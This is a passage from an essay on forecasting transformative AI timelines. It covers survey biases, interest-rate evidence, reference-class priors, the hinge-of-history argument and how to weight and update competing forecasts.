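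The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress at least twice. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 they expected AI to score 33% on a difficult coding benchmark by 2030, and that GPT-5.2 reached that score after the survey closed. In spring 2026 they expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before that survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

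The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Their year-end forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which would take the horizon past eight hours in autumn 2027. So they either expected a sharp slowdown or had not compared their two answers. Superforecasters were closer to the trend, with a median of 2028. Expertise doesn't reliably improve accuracy on near-term questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

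Famous individuals have a worse record, at least on the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger. By September 2026, it had judged four of five settled predictions wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the most publicised predictions, and five cases chosen that way don't show how accurate forecasters usually are.

### Who makes the forecasts?

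People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, attend conferences about it and answer surveys on its arrival. A survey from 2012 and 2013 gave a median estimate of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited AI researchers. The AGI groups also gave the earliest dates.

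The AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through X and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. About a year earlier, published AI researchers had given 2047 for the same milestone. Progress during that year may explain some of the 17-year difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

Grace and colleagues checked their survey for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. They could only compare groups by observable differences, such as where people worked, so people with strong views about AI could still have been more likely to reply. The respondents are also experts in building AI, not in forecasting. In all three of the group's surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave significantly earlier dates than those with one from North America, which is hard to explain by technical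 knowledge alone.

The early dates could still be right despite this selection. Strong evidence that AGI was near would also draw people into the field, and staff at AI companies see unreleased models that outsiders can't. But those staff have money and reputations at stake. When many people from the same small community agree, their forecasts should count for much less than the same number of independent ones.

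### What do interest rates imply?

Investors lose money if their forecasts are wrong. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or to die soon. Either belief should reduce saving and raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, but long-term real rates were low at the time, below about 2%.

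A standard formula shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth.

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Investors who only think explosive growth is possible would demand much less. Suppose there is a probability p that, before a bond matures in T years, people become so rich that its payout is nearly worthless to them, or die. The bond's price then falls to about (1 − p) of its normal level, which raises its yearly return by roughly −ln(1 − p) ÷ T:

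| Probability before the bond matures | Extra return on a 10-year bond | Extra return on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Low interest rates in 2023 were therefore good evidence that investors didn't consider such a transformation likely within ten years. They were much weaker evidence against a 10% chance within thirty years, since inflation, government borrowing and central banks can easily move rates by half a percentage point.

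Investors could also be wrong. A trader who expects AGI can bet that interest rates will rise, but may have to wait years for others to agree, and gains nothing from a bet that pays out only after a catastrophe. Interest rates also depend on how much people expect to consume, and only indirectly on what AI can do. An investor who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 but slow economic change for decades afterwards would have little reason to demand a higher return.

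## How should rival reference periods and base rates be weighed?

Transformative AI would fit several reference classes: ambitious research goals, general-purpose technologies, breaks in the growth of the world economy, and things AI enthusiasts have promised. The base rates for these classes suggest timelines of anything from a few years to many centuries. People tend to pick the class that suits what they already believe. Forecasters call the resulting argument "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with another class.

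### Why base rates help, and when they don't

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel that expected to finish writing a school textbook in about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years. Forecasting from the record of similar cases, while ignoring the details of the current one, became known as the outside view. Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, found that the best forecasters often start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details.

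Kahneman's base rate was useful because many teams had tried nearly the same job. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo recalls someone arguing that we must use the outside view for AGI because nobody has ever seen it arrive. He replies that this is backwards, since the method would work much better if we had seen AGI arrive many times.

Kokotajlo thinks people now use "outside view" for almost anything, including extending a trend, deferring to a crowd and feeling that a claim is too weird. He estimates that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. He lists Cotra's biological anchors among both the things people call outside views and the things they call inside views.

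The term "outside view" has a good reputation because of forecasts based on reference classes, but people also apply it to looser methods that haven't earned that reputation. For example, someone who suspects that AI researchers are biased towards early dates might add five years to their own forecast and call this taking the outside view. They chose the five years by intuition, and probably didn't look for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo doesn't object to the methods themselves, but recommends dropping the term and naming the method used.

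This is good advice, but it doesn't settle which reference class to use. It does help to separate reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities. By this standard, steam, electricity, computers and the two great economic transitions of the past are all analogies.

Past AI hype is an even smaller reference class than it seems. Karnofsky cites a review of old forecasts that found the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. So the objection that "they always say this" rests on roughly one wave of failed predictions of human-level AI.

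### The burden-of-proof argument

Some people doubt forecasts of transformative AI even before considering the evidence about AI. A transformation this century would make our time one of the most extraordinary in history. Very few times can be that extraordinary, so the claim that ours is one of them has a low prior probability. Overcoming that takes very strong evidence, and the sceptics think informal arguments and a few years of trends aren't strong enough.

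Karnofsky once found this argument persuasive and quantifies it. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky nevertheless gives this century a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important.

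He replies that our time is already unusual, whatever happens with AI. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people built the first programmable electronic computers less than a century ago. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we are also among the first people, and early generations may have more influence over what follows. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within 10,000 years, and that chance is spread evenly, each century has a 0.1% chance of being the one when it happens.

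Moving from 0.1% to 17% still requires evidence that is about 200 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This is strong evidence, but much weaker than the original argument required.

The argument also has less to do with AI timelines than it seems, because a low prior on the whole story doesn't show which part is wrong. Karnofsky's 17% is roughly the product of three judgements: a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, at least a 50% chance that humans then stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation lasting billions of years. Someone who cuts the last figure to 1% gets a total of 0.3% without changing the two-thirds chance of transformative AI.

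Karnofsky's other reply is that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule that would always lead them to deny it is a bad one. This seems fair, although a rule that let every generation believe its own century was the most important would be worse.

Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, gives an example of how excessive doubt can make a forecast worse. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. A forecast of 20% would have given the actual result almost nine times as much probability. But Williams picked this question after the result was known, so it is weak evidence about the superforecasters' general accuracy.

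### Are we among the most influential people ever?

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the most careful version of the low-prior argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He defines a person's influence as how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later. He then asks whether we are among the million most influential people who will ever live, assuming that civilisation has a vast future.

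Before considering any evidence, MacAskill treats us as a random sample of everyone who ever lives. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is about 1 in 100 million. Raising that chance to 10% would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if we are in that group as if we are not. For comparison, a randomised trial that only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides evidence about three times as likely if its claim is true as if it is false.

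MacAskill adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but if the cards come out in perfect order, we should suspect that nobody shuffled them. If the prior is 1 in 100 million and people wrongly convince themselves that they live at the hinge of history one time in 1,000, there would be at least 100,000 mistaken believers for every correct one.

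Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this assumes a huge future population, when many people who think our time is pivotal think so because humanity might soon die out. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last, the prior that we are among the million most influential people from now on is at least

10% × (1 million ÷ 7.7 billion),

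or about 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's figure for a future of a trillion trillion people is 1 in a million trillion, more than thirteen orders of magnitude lower. The averaging is correct, and it shows how much of the tiny prior came from taking a long future for granted. However, a sceptic could reject the 10% chance of extinction for the same reasons as the original claim.

MacAskill concedes a great deal because today's fast growth can't last. He says that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, we should put at least a 10% chance on living within the most influential 10,000 years. Spread over a hundred centuries, that is 0.1% each, the same as Karnofsky's figure. MacAskill still questions why the most influential century would be this one rather than one of the next few dozen.

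None of this makes a third economic transition especially unlikely. The Industrial Revolution transformed the world without permanently determining its future, and AI could do the same. MacAskill's argument counts mainly against scenarios in which the first superintelligence determines everything that follows.

### What should a prior count?

MacAskill mentions that Toby Ord prefers a relative of Laplace's rule, which makes a pivotal event more likely early in history than late. In a simple version, if something hasn't happened during an amount n of history, the chance that it happens during the next amount m is

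m ÷ (n + m).

MacAskill objects that the answer depends heavily on the reference class, and he is right:

| What counts as history | Chance in the next decade | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years of modern humans | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 years of civilisation | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 billion people ever born, with 130 million more each year | 1.3% | 12% |
| All research ever done, growing by 4% a year | 32% | 98% |

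Counting in generations instead of centuries doesn't change the odds for the next century. Modern humans have existed for 3,000 centuries, or 12,000 generations of 25 years, and the next century is four generations. One chance in 12,000 per generation is therefore about the same as one in 3,000 per century, though it sounds more damning.

The large differences come from whether every year counts equally or years with more activity count for more. The right weighting depends on what causes the event. An asteroid is as likely to hit an empty planet as a crowded one, so calendar time is a sensible measure for asteroids. Somebody has to invent transformative AI, so 290,000 years in which almost nobody did research are very weak evidence that it is hard to invent.

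That favours counting research, but 98% is absurd. The same rule would imply that people will almost certainly build a time machine this century. It treats the earliest research as a serious attempt at the goal and makes no allowance for the possibility that the goal is unachievable. Davidson's method avoids this by starting with a low first-trial probability, so it gives moderate answers even though it also counts research.

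### Combining a slow class and a fast one

A forecaster who can't choose between two reference classes can give each a weight. Suppose the class of slow, difficult technologies implies a 3% chance of transformative AI in the next decade, and the class of fast-moving AI trends implies 60%. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the slow class is the right guide and a 20% chance that the fast one is. The total is

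0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 60% = 14.4%.

The fast class supplies 12 of the 14.4 percentage points. Cutting the slow class's 3% to 1% would lower the total only to 12.8%, but halving the weight on the fast class would lower it to 8.7%. Debating how much weight to give the fast class is therefore more useful than debating the slow class's exact percentage.

Now suppose some evidence arrives that is five times as likely if the fast class is right. The odds on the fast class rise from 20:80 to 100:80, which makes its weight 56% and the total about 35%. Here is what happens if the forecaster then meets a second report:

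| Evidence | Weight on the fast class | Chance within the decade |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 14% |
| One result, five times as likely if the fast class is right | 56% | 35% |
| A second report that mostly repeats it, worth a factor of 1.2 | 60% | 37% |
| The same report, treated as a new factor of five | 86% | 52% |

Counting the evidence twice adds 17 points, when the second report was worth about two.

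Evidence about AI is easy to count twice, because time horizons and capability indices can share the same flaws. If five forecasters move their dates after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, their changes count as one piece of evidence, plus whatever their judgement adds. Anyone who chose the 20% weight because AI had been improving quickly would also count that improvement twice if they then updated on it.

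Taking a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds, as some forecasters do when combining people's opinions, would give 6% instead of 14%. The ordinary average is right here because each weight is the probability that its class is the correct guide.

Epoch AI tried something similar with five timeline models and forecasts from 2022. Cotra's biological anchors gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and Davidson's priors gave 11% for AGI. One staff member put 42% of the weight on Cotra's model and 50% on Davidson's, while another put 83% on Cotra's and 8% on Davidson's. Including the other three models, the first set of weights implies about a 26% chance by 2050 and the second about 41%. Epoch AI warned that the choice of averaging method mattered even more than the weights.

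### Testing a reference period

The weights don't have to be pure taste. Reference periods differ in quality, and there are some reasonable ways to check them.

A reference period should start when something that drives the trend changed. The fast METR trend fits this rule fairly well, because AI companies began releasing reasoning models in 2024. The fall in birth rates similarly justifies measuring economic growth from about 1880. No such change justifies the window that gives one economic transition in 300 years.

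A reference period also deserves more weight if people chose it before they saw what it implied. Davidson's 1956 start meets this standard, but the alternative start of 2012 relies on hindsight. METR's faster trend began as a pattern in existing data, but later models have also fit it.

Running a method on earlier data is a harder test. Roodman's growth equation did badly, with predictions that were too low for the nineteenth century and too high for recent decades. Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning and other models did better, but that test covered only six months at a time, so it gives only modest support to a forecast of 2035.

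Finally, a good estimate shouldn't change much when somebody adds or drops a few years of data. Anthropic's first estimate of its own acceleration fails this test badly, because moving the break by three months more than doubled the estimate. The estimated productivity lag for computers and Roodman's forecast of explosive growth also depend heavily on where the record starts.

This last check can mislead when a trend really has changed. If AI progress sped up in 2024, adding earlier years should lengthen the estimated doubling time, and that is no reason to distrust the newer rate. A better check is to vary the dates on one side of the suspected break. Greenblatt's estimate from August 2025 and METR's from November 2026 both give a much faster rate than the old trend, so the fast rate looks reasonably stable, though the record is short.

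None of these reference periods passes every test. The fast AI trend does better than the long economic record, which is a reason to give it more weight in forecasts for the next two or three years. But the trend is less than three years old, so it is much weaker evidence about a date twenty years away, however well it does on the tests.

### Broad timelines

In March 2026 Ord argued that we shouldn't try to decide between short and long timelines. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, and many of them know things the others don't. Someone who gives a narrow range of dates has to believe that nearly everyone whose estimate falls outside it sees the matter less clearly. Ord's median was 2038 for AI that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% range ran from three to a hundred years away.

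Ord also points out that people known for short timelines are less certain than their reputations suggest. At the time, Kokotajlo's forecast implied that AI matching top experts had a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later.

Ord thinks uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive doesn't let anyone pick the date they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year has to allow for an eruption, even though it probably won't happen. Slow projects can still be worthwhile despite the chance that AI arrives early. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book would keep roughly 80% of its expected value.

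Disagreement among experts is a strong reason to avoid narrow forecasts, but it is better evidence for a wide range of dates than for any particular median. Two forecasts could both run from 2027 to 2060, one with a median of 2031 and the other with a median of 2045, and they would call for different plans. Deciding whose disagreement counts is also a choice of reference class, since staff at AI companies, published researchers and economists would each give a different median.

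A range of a hundred years can also hide a forecaster's failure to update after repeated surprises, because almost any result is compatible with it. Joe Carlsmith describes a similar problem among people who expect the next AI model to be much better, yet plan to worry about AI's dangers only once they have seen it. If your beliefs are consistent, you can't be more than 50% confident that your probability for something will later double. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 20% chance within five years, but is 60% sure that next year's models will raise that to 40%. Even if every other outcome would lower it to zero, their probability should already be 24%.

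Carlsmith accepts that some predictable movement is reasonable. A wide distribution, for example, shifts later with each year that transformative AI doesn't arrive. But if only the passing of time ever moves it, the forecaster is treating all progress short of transformative AI as irrelevant. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down in advance which results would change their forecast, and by how much. If a forecaster at 14% agrees that a result is five times as likely in the fast world but stays at 14% after seeing it, they have made a mistake, however wide their range.
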